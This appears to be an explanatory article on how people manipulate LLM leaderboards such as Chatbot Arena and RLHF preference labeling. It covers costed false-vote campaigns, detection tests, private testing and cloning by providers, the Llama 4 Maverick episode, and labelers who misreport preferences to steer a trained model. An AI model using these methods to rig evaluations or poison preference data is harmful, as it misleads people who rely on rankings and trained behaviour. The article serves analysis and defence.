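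Readers can guard against much of this by checking whether the gap between two models exceeds the margins of error. Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated their tests with a stricter standard, counting two models as having swapped places only if the gap in the new order exceeded those margins. Meeting this standard took about 13 times as many changes on average. In the Arena data, for example, reversing one vote swapped the models in 22nd and 23rd place, but meeting the stricter standard took 12 reversed votes. Manipulators would gain less from changing a few votes if leaderboards reported near-equal models as tied.

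### Raising the cost

Leaderboards can also make false votes more expensive. Huang and colleagues put the cost of a campaign at

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

N is the number of actions the campaign needs, and m is the number the site allows per account. The brackets round N/m up to a whole number of accounts. Each account costs c_account, and each action costs c_action. Preparing to recognize the models has a one-time cost, c_detector, which the team estimated at $440.

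On a site with no defenses, one account is enough and each action is practically free, so the campaign costs $440. Arena has always had some protection against bots, so this was never the situation there. The table applies the formula to the move from fifth to first, which takes 206,000 interactions. The prices of $1 per account and 1 cent per CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, are illustrative.

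| Defense | Accounts needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $440 |
| Login, 100 interactions per account | 2,060 | $2,500 |
| The same, with a CAPTCHA each time | 2,060 | $4,560 |
| Login, 10 interactions per account, with a CAPTCHA each time | 20,600 | $23,100 |

The number of accounts needed depends heavily on whether the site limits votes or prompts. If it allowed 100 votes per account but unlimited prompts, the manipulator would need only 32 accounts to cast the 3,127 votes, instead of 2,060. Limiting prompts is a much stronger defense, but it also affects people who use the site for free answers and rarely vote.

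Login requirements help enforce the limit m, because without them a person who reaches it can start again under a new identity. But they may also change who takes part, and how. Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous, for instance by avoiding personal questions. The leaderboard would then measure something slightly different.

The team suggests basing rate limits on ordinary users' activity, for example by setting them at the median. The average user in the records cast 3.5 votes, so even a low limit would leave most people unaffected. But Arena allows repeated voting, so any limit on the live site is probably high.

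Huang and colleagues also propose ignoring already-used prompts or giving them less weight. They estimate that this would add about $2.20 to the cost of each action, or roughly $453,000 for the move from fifth to first. If the estimate is right, this is by far the most expensive obstacle. It is probably too high, because they assume that the manipulator must prepare for every prompt separately, and Min and colleagues could recognize models fairly well on prompts they had not prepared for. Voting on every pair would also reduce the number of comparisons needed.

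In the formula, the manipulator buys accounts. But a company's fans already have email addresses and spare time, and a thousand of them would need only about 200 interactions each. CAPTCHAs would barely slow them down, because they are real people. Huang and colleagues concede that no site could fully stop a manipulator with enough money to hire large numbers of real users.

Fleisig and colleagues instead suggest stopping users from viewing many comparisons without voting. This would hinder a manipulator who votes only when a particular model appears. It would do little against one who votes on every pair, and it would annoy honest users who only want an answer.

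### Spotting false voters

A site can also look for false votes after users have cast them. Huang and colleagues propose a likelihood test, which asks how probable a user's votes would be if the user had ordinary tastes. Suppose somebody votes on 20 pairs, and in each pair 80% of other voters prefer the same model. An ordinary user will side with the minority about four times. The test computes

T = −2 × ln(probability of these votes from an ordinary user)

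T is about 20 for a user who sides with the minority four times, and −2 × (8 ln 0.8 + 12 ln 0.2), or about 42, for one who does so 12 times. The site then simulates many ordinary users and counts how many score at least as high as the real user. About one in 10,000 would score 42 or more. Huang and colleagues flag a user when this share is below 1%.

The threshold can also flag honest users. If 1% of them look unusual enough to cross it by chance, a site with 477,322 honest users could wrongly flag up to about 4,800. It will flag others because their tastes really are different. Someone who writes only in Persian, and votes for the one model that handles Persian well, may look just like a partisan. Deleting such votes would make the leaderboard cleaner but less representative. A flag is therefore a better reason to investigate an account than to discard its votes automatically.

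In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the test caught a naive manipulator but missed one who knew what ordinary voting looks like. Min and colleagues found that it caught their cruder strategies, but its detection rate fell to about 20% against a more careful one. The test works best alongside a login requirement, which links each person's votes to one account and so provides more votes from each person to analyze.

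Min and colleagues tested a filter that screens individual votes rather than voters. It discards any vote against a model that is a strong favorite under the existing scores. With the cutoff set at a 70% chance of winning, a manipulator who voted on every pair gained 6 or 7 places instead of about 10. But if a model has a 71% chance of winning, 29% of honest votes on that pair should go against it, and the filter would discard those too. The favorite would then never lose in the new votes, so the filter would also hide evidence that the old ranking was wrong.

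### Publishing slightly wrong scores

Informed manipulators are hard to catch with the likelihood test partly because the leaderboard is public, so anyone can infer from it how ordinary users vote. Huang and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the published scores and keeping the true scores private. A manipulator who uses the published ranking to imitate ordinary voters will then copy its errors too. Honest voters judge the answers in front of them, so their votes still follow the true scores.

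The site can divide the probability of a user's votes under the published scores by their probability under the true scores. A high ratio suggests that the user is basing their votes on the leaderboard. In the team's simulations, adding more noise to the published scores made manipulators easier to catch but moved models further from their true ranks.

Adding noise to the scores makes the leaderboard less accurate. Suppose two models' true scores are 3 points apart, the average gap between neighbors near the top. If the site adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points to each score, it will publish the two models in the wrong order about a third of the time. This hardly matters to someone choosing a model, because the two are almost equally good, but it matters a great deal to a company that wants to announce first place, which could fairly complain that chance had decided the result.

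Adding noise to the scores would also conflict with Arena's openness about its code and data. Manipulators could recover the true scores if the released votes were complete enough to reproduce them, but with less complete data, outsiders could no longer check the ranking. For a company that sells evaluations, losing that outside check may be worse than the manipulation.

### Has anyone done it?

These simulations are not evidence that anyone has rigged Arena. In a note in Huang and colleagues' January 2025 paper, Arena's developers said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. No confirmed case appears to have become public since.

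At least one person, posting anonymously on an internet forum, has claimed to have made more than $10,000 by casting false votes on Arena to win bets on its ranking. Arena's team replied that its safeguards would have dealt with such votes, but some readers thought this fell short of saying that the safeguards had blocked them. The claim is unverified, and the poster may simply have made lucky bets.

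People with no connection to any AI company can profit from a change in Arena's leaderboard by betting on it. Struct's *Will Meta have a #1 AI model this year* shows a betting market that pays out according to the leaderboard. Another market listed there, on the score a new Claude model would have when it entered the leaderboard, had attracted $77,500 in trades. Because these bets have a deadline, a brief change in the ranking may be enough for the bettors, even if Arena later removes the false votes.

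It is hard to tell from outside how well Arena is protected today. In January 2025, Huang and colleagues wrote that it already had bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users, and that login and a CAPTCHA system were on the way. For details they referred readers to LMArena's 2024 *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which is now marked as out of date. The current policy covers which models qualify, how the site samples them and what data it shares, but not login, rate limits, CAPTCHAs or the removal of false votes. Withholding these details is sensible, since published rules are easier to get around.

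The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A crude campaign would probably leave traces, such as a burst of one-sided votes from new accounts, and Arena has a strong commercial reason to look for them. But a careful campaign might look like ordinary disagreement, and outsiders can't run the likelihood test on the full record because Arena publishes only a fraction of its votes.

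Providers would be better placed than fans or gamblers to run such a campaign, because they know their own models well and the hidden names are less of an obstacle to them. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, did not look for false votes, but they noted that Arena told providers when testing of their models began and which aliases the models were using. They warned that this could make manipulation easier.

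## Model providers who choose what the voters see

A provider can raise its leaderboard rank without any false votes. Voters judge only the answers they see, which depend on the models providers enter and the prompts users type.

### Testing in private and keeping the best

Arena lets providers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. Users vote on them as usual, the provider learns the scores, and Arena then removes the models without publishing the results. A provider with several versions of a new model can test them all and release the one that scores highest.

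In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues tried to find out which providers were testing anonymous models on LMArena. They assembled records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected 5,800 comparisons from the live site in early 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. From the answers, they attributed 27 models on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. They attributed ten models to Google, one to the startup Reka, and none to academic labs. They acknowledge that most of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Models can also be wrong about who made them, but LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* does not dispute the count.

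Picking the best of several scores raises the expected result even if all the versions are equally good. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the provider can expect its announced score to be 31 points above its typical version's. Near the top of Arena's leaderboard, where neighbors are about 3 points apart, a gain of that size would raise a model about ten places.

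Scores differ partly because of luck in the votes and partly because some versions are better. The standard deviation from luck alone is about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

| Versions tested | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain from luck alone, 3,000 votes each | Gain if the total spread is 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 11 points |
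| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points | 31 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points | 40 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points | 45 points |

If the total spread is 20 points, real differences account for about 90% of the variance. A provider that picks the best of ten would then keep about 28 of its 31 points no matter how many new votes came in, because only 3 points would be luck.

Singh and colleagues report two different results for their simulation. Their summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text and appendix give about 50 points from 20 versions. The first result implies a spread of about 65 points between versions, and the second about 27. The smaller figure may be a correction, since LMArena objected to a claim of more than 100 points in what it called the original plot.

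The team also tried private testing on the live site. They entered two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were identical. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. The team then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

The margins of error for the identical copies were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is quite ordinary. LMArena correctly replied that the overlapping margins were no evidence of a real difference, but this doesn't answer the complaint that a provider can collect several scores that vary by luck and publish only the best. Choosing the better copy gained half the gap, or 8.5 points for the small model and 19 for the large one, because a provider that entered one copy at random would on average have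 scored midway between the two.

### What Arena disputed and what it changed

LMArena estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that this gain disappears as new votes arrive. The table gives 14 points for luck alone in the same situation, and a rougher formula in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7, so the two sides' estimates of luck are fairly close. They disagree mostly about gains from real differences between the tested models. LMArena considers these gains legitimate because it thinks a good benchmark should help providers find their best model.

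This is a reasonable defense if every provider has the same chance to test. LMArena said that any provider could submit as many private versions as it liked, within the site's capacity, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025. But a company that trains 27 versions has more to choose from than one that can afford two. The version it keeps is also the one Arena's voters liked best, which may not be the best one for a hospital or a law firm.

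The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. LMArena pointed out that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but promised to state explicitly in a later version that providers could test several variants. It also promised to mark retired models. If a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would label a model's score provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release.

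Arena's current policy goes further in one respect, marking the score of any anonymously tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, however many versions the provider tested. But it no longer specifies how many votes are enough. If Arena keeps the old votes in the calculation, new votes reduce the advantage of having picked a lucky version but don't remove it. For example, a provider that picks the best of ten identical versions with 2,000 votes each starts with an expected advantage of 12 points. Another 2,000 votes for that version would reduce this to 6 points, which is still worth about two places near the top.

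Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit each provider to perhaps three versions at a time, but Arena did neither. Providers may still test several versions and withdraw an unreleased model before its score has settled, although they can no longer stop a test once the model is public. Arena did start a public list of retired models in June 2025. It also said that from July 2025 it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but its current policy promises only a fraction of the platform's data.

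### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on the Arena leaderboard that the public couldn't get. Its launch announcement cited an Arena score of 1417 for this "experimental chat version". The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Maverick quickly took second place. Meta released a different version for download. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed the downloadable version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the answers on the leaderboard.

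LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons so that people could see what voters had seen. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the released version to the leaderboard. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that this version ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and quotes a user's post putting it in 32nd place.

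Meta had labeled the entry "Experimental", and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena did not specifically forbid customized versions. Meta said it experiments with many variants, and its vice president for generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark data. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, so his charge covers more than Arena.

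The voters compared the answers on their screens, and many preferred the experimental model's. The score was misleading only because readers took it for the score of the model they could download. Under Arena's current rules, a provider that wants an early listing for a model must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the listing until it can test the model again.

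### Entering other models to help your own

A provider can also gain from the entry of a model that cannot win. Suppose three of five voters prefer model B to model A, and the other two prefer A to B. If only A and B are on the leaderboard, B wins 3–2. Then model C joins the leaderboard. All five voters prefer A to C, but A's two supporters honestly prefer C to B. A gains five wins over C and B gains only three, so A now leads by 7 wins to 6. In the earlier five-voter example, A's supporters produced the same totals by lying about C, but here all five voters report their true preferences.

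Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic nomination. For each entry in the Arena dataset from their voting experiments, they looked for the model whose copies would raise its rank the most. They added up to ten copies of that model, gave them the same results as the original, and recalculated the ranking. The largest rise was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, but most were between one and seven places.

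Ordinary entries can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. When the team removed one family of models from the data, other models moved by up to four places relative to each other. Some of this movement came from having fewer votes, but removing the same number of votes at random did not reproduce all of it. The presence of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had more votes than any other model, raised six models by one to three places.

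Fleisig and colleagues knew of no protection against strategic nomination. But Arena now says it lists only first-party foundation models, which should stop a provider from entering copies of a rival's model. The provider would instead have to build its own models that lose to its favorite and beat the favorite's rivals, which is a lot of work to gain a few places in the ranking. A smaller arena with looser entry rules would be easier to manipulate.

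### Entering the same model more than once

Strategic nomination works because voters have different tastes. Hays and colleagues show that a provider can also benefit from cloning its own model, which means entering a copy or near copy of it, even when all voters share the same tastes and behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

Each clone receives its own votes, so chance affects each clone's score separately. If ten providers enter one model each and all ten are equally good, each provider has a 10% chance of coming first. If one provider enters five copies instead, it has five of the 14 entries and a 36% chance. Private testing works the same way, except that clones are all public and the provider benefits because people look at its best-placed entry.

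An extra entry also affects the scores of all the other models, which could hurt the provider. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect shrinks as votes on each pair of models accumulate. With enough models and votes, another copy helps if the model has a real chance of winning a leaderboard its provider cares about and the provider isn't already almost certain to win it. This could be the overall leaderboard or a narrower one, such as the ranking of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

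The team estimated the gains by treating Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as the models' true quality and simulating new votes. Some models rose at least seven places with a single clone. The gains were larger on leaderboards with few votes, such as those for coding and expert questions, where each pair of models had an average of 30 votes or fewer. As with false votes, a model gained more if several others had scores close to its own.

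### Making providers pick their winner in advance

Banning clones would be difficult because a provider can make small changes to a copy, and the site often can't inspect the model's internals. Hays and colleagues instead propose a ranking method called You-Rank-We-Rank, which removes nearly all the benefit of submitting clones without having to identify them.

1. Each provider ranks its own entries from best to worst.
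2. The site calculates Bradley-Terry scores from the votes as usual.
3. The site goes down each provider's list and lowers any score that is higher than one above it. In symbols, the corrected score of model j is the lowest original score among j and all the entries its provider ranked above j.
4. The site ranks all the models by their corrected scores.

Suppose a provider enters two copies of a model, X1 and X2, and ranks X1 first. If X1 scores 1480 and X2 scores 1495, the site lowers X2 to 1480. If the scores are reversed, X1 keeps its 1495. Either way, the provider's best score is the one X1 received, so entering X2 doesn't give it a second chance at a higher score. The provider has to rank the copies beforehand, when it can't know which one will be lucky.

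Hays and colleagues prove that a provider can gain almost nothing by submitting anything other than one copy of each distinct model. The maximum gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair, so quadrupling the votes halves it. This holds however providers rank their own models. The guarantee is weakest where votes are scarce, which is also where cloning helps a provider most under the present system. If providers rank their own models correctly, the method can't increase the largest error in any model's score. In further simulations, it improved the accuracy of the overall ranking even when providers got their own rankings partly wrong.

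You-Rank-We-Rank also has providers rank their own models, and they sometimes have a reason to misreport. A company might have a closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight model. Neither can win the overall leaderboard, but the open one could come first among open-weight models. If the company honestly ranks the closed model higher, an unlucky score for that model would also lower the open model's standing. The company is better off ranking the open model higher.

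This incentive fades as votes accumulate. Hays and colleagues also suggest correcting scores separately within each leaderboard, so that a closed model can't affect a ranking it doesn't compete in. Another variant ignores the provider's order when the votes already clearly separate two models. With enough votes, this variant gives the right ranking even if providers lie or don't know which of their models is better.

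A company that has tested ten versions in private can still enter only the best one, and You-Rank-We-Rank would have nothing to correct. Hays and colleagues consider private testing useful as long as the public ranking uses only new votes, because it helps providers rank their own models. Their proofs also assume that all voters have the same tastes, so the proofs don't rule out strategic nomination.

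### Choosing the prompts

Users decide what to ask, so a model's supporters can ask for whatever it does best. If it is unusually good at Hungarian, for example, they can write in Hungarian and vote honestly, without having to work out which model wrote which answer.

Fleisig and colleagues simulated this by finding the language in which each model ranked highest, then copying existing votes in that language to add as many as 10,000 more. Models rose by up to 15 places. Reka-core went from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and a small Llama 3.1 model went from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. As few as 500 added prompts could change a model's rank. Steering towards categories such as math or creative writing also raised models by up to 14 places.

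These figures are probably too high for some languages. A language could qualify with only 20 votes, which gives its win rate a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Choosing the best of about 40 languages favors lucky results, just as choosing the best of ten private versions does. The simulation copied the lucky votes hundreds of times. New prompts from real Hungarian speakers would probably have shown a smaller advantage.

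Combining added copies with chosen prompts raised one model by 45 places in a field of 55, not counting the copies. Only nine models rose by more than ten places.

Checks that catch false votes help little here, since each vote is what an honest user would have cast on that prompt. A sudden rise in Hungarian prompts might stand out, but the mix of prompts also changes for innocent reasons. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A site can reduce the effect by balancing groups of prompts, but then someone has to decide how much weight Hungarian prompts should get.

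Changes in the prompts also affect the rankings of retired models. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, with the second kind becoming more common halfway through. When they retired one model at that point, the final ranking differed from the ranking when all four stayed. The retired model had been strong on the second task against two of its rivals, but its record came mostly from the first. On Arena itself, they found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

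Developers also reuse arena prompts to test later models. Fleisig and colleagues warn that if the chosen prompts are skewed towards one model's strengths, those tests would favor similar models too.

### Training for the leaderboard

A provider can also train its model on the kind of prompts that arena users write. It can collect these prompts by entering models in the arena, because it receives the prompts its models answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI and Google had received 20.4% and 19.2% of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Past prompts are useful because some recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

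Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different amounts of such data to see how much it helps. They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. GPT-4o judged the copies' answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
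| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. LMArena objected that a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a model differs from Arena, where humans vote. The objection is fair, although the two rankings have agreed closely in the past. It's unclear how much of the gain came from gaming. Practice on real users' requests may make a chatbot better at answering them, and there is little reason to expect it to improve a multiple-choice score.

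*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats this kind of training as a game. Hays and colleagues describe it as a Stackelberg game, in which the benchmark's designer moves first by setting the rules, and developers respond by deciding how much to spend on training that improves their scores. According to *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), the central question is whether the models end up ranked by their underlying quality once every developer has responded to the others.

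Suppose providers A and B are competing for first place, which is worth five units of money. Without special training, A's model would score 60 and B's would score 57, and each extra point costs one unit. B can spend four units to reach 61 and take the lead. A then spends two to reach 62. B would now have to spend more than five units to get ahead again, so it stops spending. A no longer needs its two extra points and drops them, which makes it worthwhile for B to start again. The spending never settles, and the better model leads only some of the time.

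Chen, Zhang and Hardt analyze a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the evaluator gives every model the same benchmark-specific training before scoring it. If this training adds five points to both models in the example, A scores 65 and B scores 62. A developer gains little by training for the benchmark beforehand, provided that its training teaches the model much the same things as the evaluator's. B then has no reason to spend its four units, and A has no reason to respond.

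Tune-before-test suits a fixed benchmark better than an arena, because an arena has no fixed task to train for. The evaluator must also train each model, which providers of closed models may not allow. Arenas can more easily change how they turn votes into scores, which can affect what developers build. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* describes work by Donahue and Raghavan (2026) showing that ranking models by ordinary win rate can push developers towards similar models, while some weighted win rates encourage them to specialize.

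## Labelers who want to steer the model being trained

A labeler's comparisons affect how a model behaves, unlike arena votes, which affect how a finished model ranks. A labeler who wants a chatbot to give shorter answers, or to speak well of a political party, therefore has a reason to consider how each comparison will change the model. Most research on this kind of strategic labeling is mathematical, and much less is known about how real labelers behave.

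### A labeler's weights

In the model that Kleine Buening and colleagues use, k labelers each compare n pairs of answers, which the developer chooses in advance. A list of d numbers, called features, describes each answer. They might measure its length, accuracy or politeness. Each labeler has a weight for every feature, positive if they want more of it and negative if they want less. The labeler's reward from an answer is

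reward = weight 1 × feature 1 + … + weight d × feature d

Honest labelers choose between two answers with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the labeler's reward for each answer. Suppose answer A scores one unit higher than B on accuracy and is otherwise the same. A labeler whose weight on accuracy is 1 chooses A 73% of the time, and one whose weight is 5 chooses it more than 99% of the time. Labelers can therefore exaggerate how much they care about a quality by always choosing the answer that scores higher on it.

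A strategic labeler makes up a false set of weights, then labels as if those weights were real. The labeler wants the finished model's answers to score well on their true weights. The developer wants to maximize welfare, the average reward across all labelers.

Under these definitions, a labeler is honest if they sincerely want flattering answers about a party and always vote for them. A strategyproof method would ensure that this labeler gains nothing by pretending to want something else, but it would not stop them from voting this way. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the labelers represent the people the model will serve, so their tastes are supposed to count. If the developer instead asked which answer was more accurate, the same votes would be misreports, and the theory would not protect against them.

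### How one labeler can overrule the rest

Suppose labeler 1 cares only about feature 1 and labeler 2 only about feature 2, each with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on feature 1 and 0 on feature 2. If both labelers are honest, A wins with a total reward of 1 against B's 0.75. But labeler 1 can falsely claim to dislike feature 2, with a weight of −1. A's apparent total then drops to 0.5, and B wins. Labeler 1's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and labeler 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

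Kleine Buening and colleagues use this example to show that labelers can manipulate Pessimistic Social Welfare, a published training method that estimates each labeler's weights separately and maximizes the total reward. A similar example shows that labelers can also manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off labeler.

A labeler can do far more damage by exaggerating the importance of a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose ten labelers each put a weight of 1 on accuracy, and an eleventh cares only about mentions of a certain product. Style A scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0 on mentions. Style B scores 0 on accuracy, 0.01 on mentions, and 1 on semicolon use.

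| | Total for style A | Total for style B | Developer picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 9 | 0.01 | A |
| Eleventh labeler claims a weight of 10 on semicolons and 0 on everything else | 9 | 10 | B |
| True rewards | 9 | 0.01 | |

The false report cuts the total reward from 9 to 0.01, all of which goes to the eleventh labeler. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the mention of the product ever fainter to show that a single labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

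This lie works only because the eleventh labeler can claim a weight ten times as large as anyone else's. A developer could prevent that by rescaling every labeler's weights to the same overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares). Rescaling would not stop the lie in the two-labeler example, though, because Labeler 1's false weights would shrink to about 0.71 and −0.71, and B would still win by 0.53 to 0.50.

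### What it costs to remove the incentive

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one under which no labeler can ever gain by lying, does badly in some situations. If there are k labelers and each one's best possible reward is 1, such a method achieves at most 1/k of the best achievable average reward in the worst case. That limit is 10% with ten labelers and would be 0.7% with the 143 people behind Anthropic's preference dataset.

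A developer could do as well by picking one labeler at random and ignoring the others. This is strategyproof, meaning that no labeler can gain by misreporting their preferences. If rewards are never negative, it also achieves on average at least 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of labelers.

The proof turns any election with k voters into a training problem in which the voters are labelers and a single prompt has one possible answer for each candidate. Each answer has its own feature, so labelers can rank the answers in any order. A labeler gets a reward of 1 from their first choice, slightly less than 1 from their second, and almost nothing from the rest. The winner of the election is the candidate whose answer the training method picks. If labelers cannot gain by lying to the training method, voters cannot gain by lying in the election. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite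 theorem, the election must then have a dictator or allow at most two candidates to win.

Both possibilities can turn out badly. Suppose labeler 1 is the dictator and likes X best, with Y a close second, while everyone else ranks Y first and X last. The method picks X, for a total reward of 1, although Y would have given almost k. If only two answers can ever win, then in some cases every labeler will think both are nearly worthless.

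This classic theorem is enough for training methods that do not use chance, because whether a labeler gains by lying then depends only on the order of their preferences. For methods that do use chance, Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on Gibbard's 1978 paper, and their argument has a gap. In their example, every labeler has a different first choice but the same second choice, and they assume that a rule controlled by one labeler picks that labeler's first choice. But a developer could discard half the answers at random and let a random labeler choose from the rest, which is also strategyproof. About a quarter of the time, this would remove the labeler's first choice but leave the shared second choice, which the labeler would then choose. The rule would therefore achieve about a quarter of the best welfare in that example, however many labelers there were.

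This rule fails on a harder example. If each labeler has twenty near-favorites that nobody else likes, at least one of them will almost always survive the draw, and the shared option will almost never win. So the 1/k limit probably holds for any method that uses only the order of labelers' preferences. But training methods also learn how strongly labelers feel. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) that describing all the strategyproof lotteries when strength of preference counts is a long-standing open problem.

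### Taking the median

To do better than 1/k, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption about the features and replace the average of the labelers' weights with the median. Suppose five labelers have weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 on some feature. The mean is 0.46 and the median is 0.4. If the labeler at 0.9 claims 3.0 instead, the mean rises to 0.88, but the median stays at 0.4. This labeler can move the median only by reporting less than 0.4, which would lower it.

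Exaggeration is most harmful when labelers disagree about whether a feature is good or bad. Suppose the other four weights were −0.2, −0.3, −0.4 and −0.5. The honest mean would be −0.1, but the same lie would raise it to 0.32, and the developer would train the model towards a feature that four out of five labelers dislike. The median would be −0.3 with or without the lie.

The algorithm, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has five steps. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's choices most probable.)

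1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that labeler's comparisons alone.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights the labeler is reporting.
3. Take one set of weights from each labeler's region and find the median for every feature separately. Do this for every possible combination.
4. For each policy, meaning each way the model could answer prompts, find the lowest reward it would get under any of these medians.
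5. Choose the policy whose lowest reward is highest.

Steps 4 and 5 are the pessimistic part. They keep the developer from choosing a policy that looks good only because there is little data about it.

The added assumption is that the developer can set the average level of each feature independently, within fixed limits. The best policy then raises every feature with a positive median to its maximum and lowers every feature with a negative median to its minimum. A median is positive when most labelers' weights are positive, so the algorithm in effect takes a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature. With only two options, a labeler can't gain by voting dishonestly. The election in the 1/k proof breaks the assumption, because making one answer more likely makes the others less likely. Features of real answers also conflict, since it is hard to be both thorough and brief.

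If the developer knew the labelers' reported weights exactly, the algorithm would be fully strategyproof under this assumption. In practice it must estimate them, and an error can turn a positive median into a negative one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the most a labeler can gain by lying is

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Quadrupling the number of comparisons per labeler roughly halves this limit. The factor κ is small when the labeler's comparisons cover the features well enough to evaluate every possible policy, including bad policies that only false reports would produce. Labelers cannot change κ, because it depends on which pairs they see, not on how they label them. They might still exaggerate their true preferences to guard against estimation errors, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this does not weaken their welfare guarantee.

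Leaving out constants and logarithms, and assuming the data cover the best policy well, the loss of welfare is at most

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

Adding labelers shrinks the first term but increases the second. To double the number of labelers without increasing the second term, the developer would need four times as many comparisons from each labeler, or eight times as many in total.

The first term also relies on the median of the labelers' weights approaching the mean as the number of labelers grows. This is reasonable if tastes are spread evenly around the average, but not if they are skewed. Suppose 10% of labelers use screen readers and badly need plain formatting, with a weight of 2, while the other 90% find it slightly dull, with a weight of −0.1. The mean is 0.11, so plain formatting would raise total welfare, but the median is −0.1 however many labelers there are. Using the median keeps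 labelers from gaining influence by exaggerating, but it also discounts the preferences of people who really do care more than others.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the method to tasks with several steps, with similar guarantees. They ran no experiments, and the constants in their formulas are unspecified, so a developer cannot use the formulas to calculate how many comparisons a real project would need.

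### Pooled training and pairs of answers

Ordinary training from human feedback pools everyone's comparisons and fits a single reward model, rather than estimating each labeler's weights. This limits how far one labeler can exaggerate, because a labeler who supplies 1% of the comparisons can falsify at most that 1%.

Wojtowicz and colleagues find that a simple form of pooled training gives labelers no reason to lie. In their setting, the trained model chooses between two answers at a time, with probabilities implied by its scores. If the mix of questions is the same in use as in training, each person is as well off on average as if the developer had picked a labeler at random for every question and copied that labeler's choice. Under that random draw, a labeler can do no better than to pick the answer they prefer. The result is exact only when labelers always pick the answer they prefer.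 Those who sometimes waver could gain a little by picking it more consistently.

This seems to contradict Siththaranjan and colleagues, who found that pooled training follows the Borda count and so rewards some false reports, but the two results assume different uses of the scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues' model always chooses between two answers, and its choices vary as much as the labelers' do. If a developer instead trains a model to give the highest-scoring of many possible answers, a false report about answer C can again decide whether A or B scores highest. Commercial chatbots have a vast number of possible answers and developers train them to get high scores, so they are probably closer to Siththaranjan and colleagues' case.

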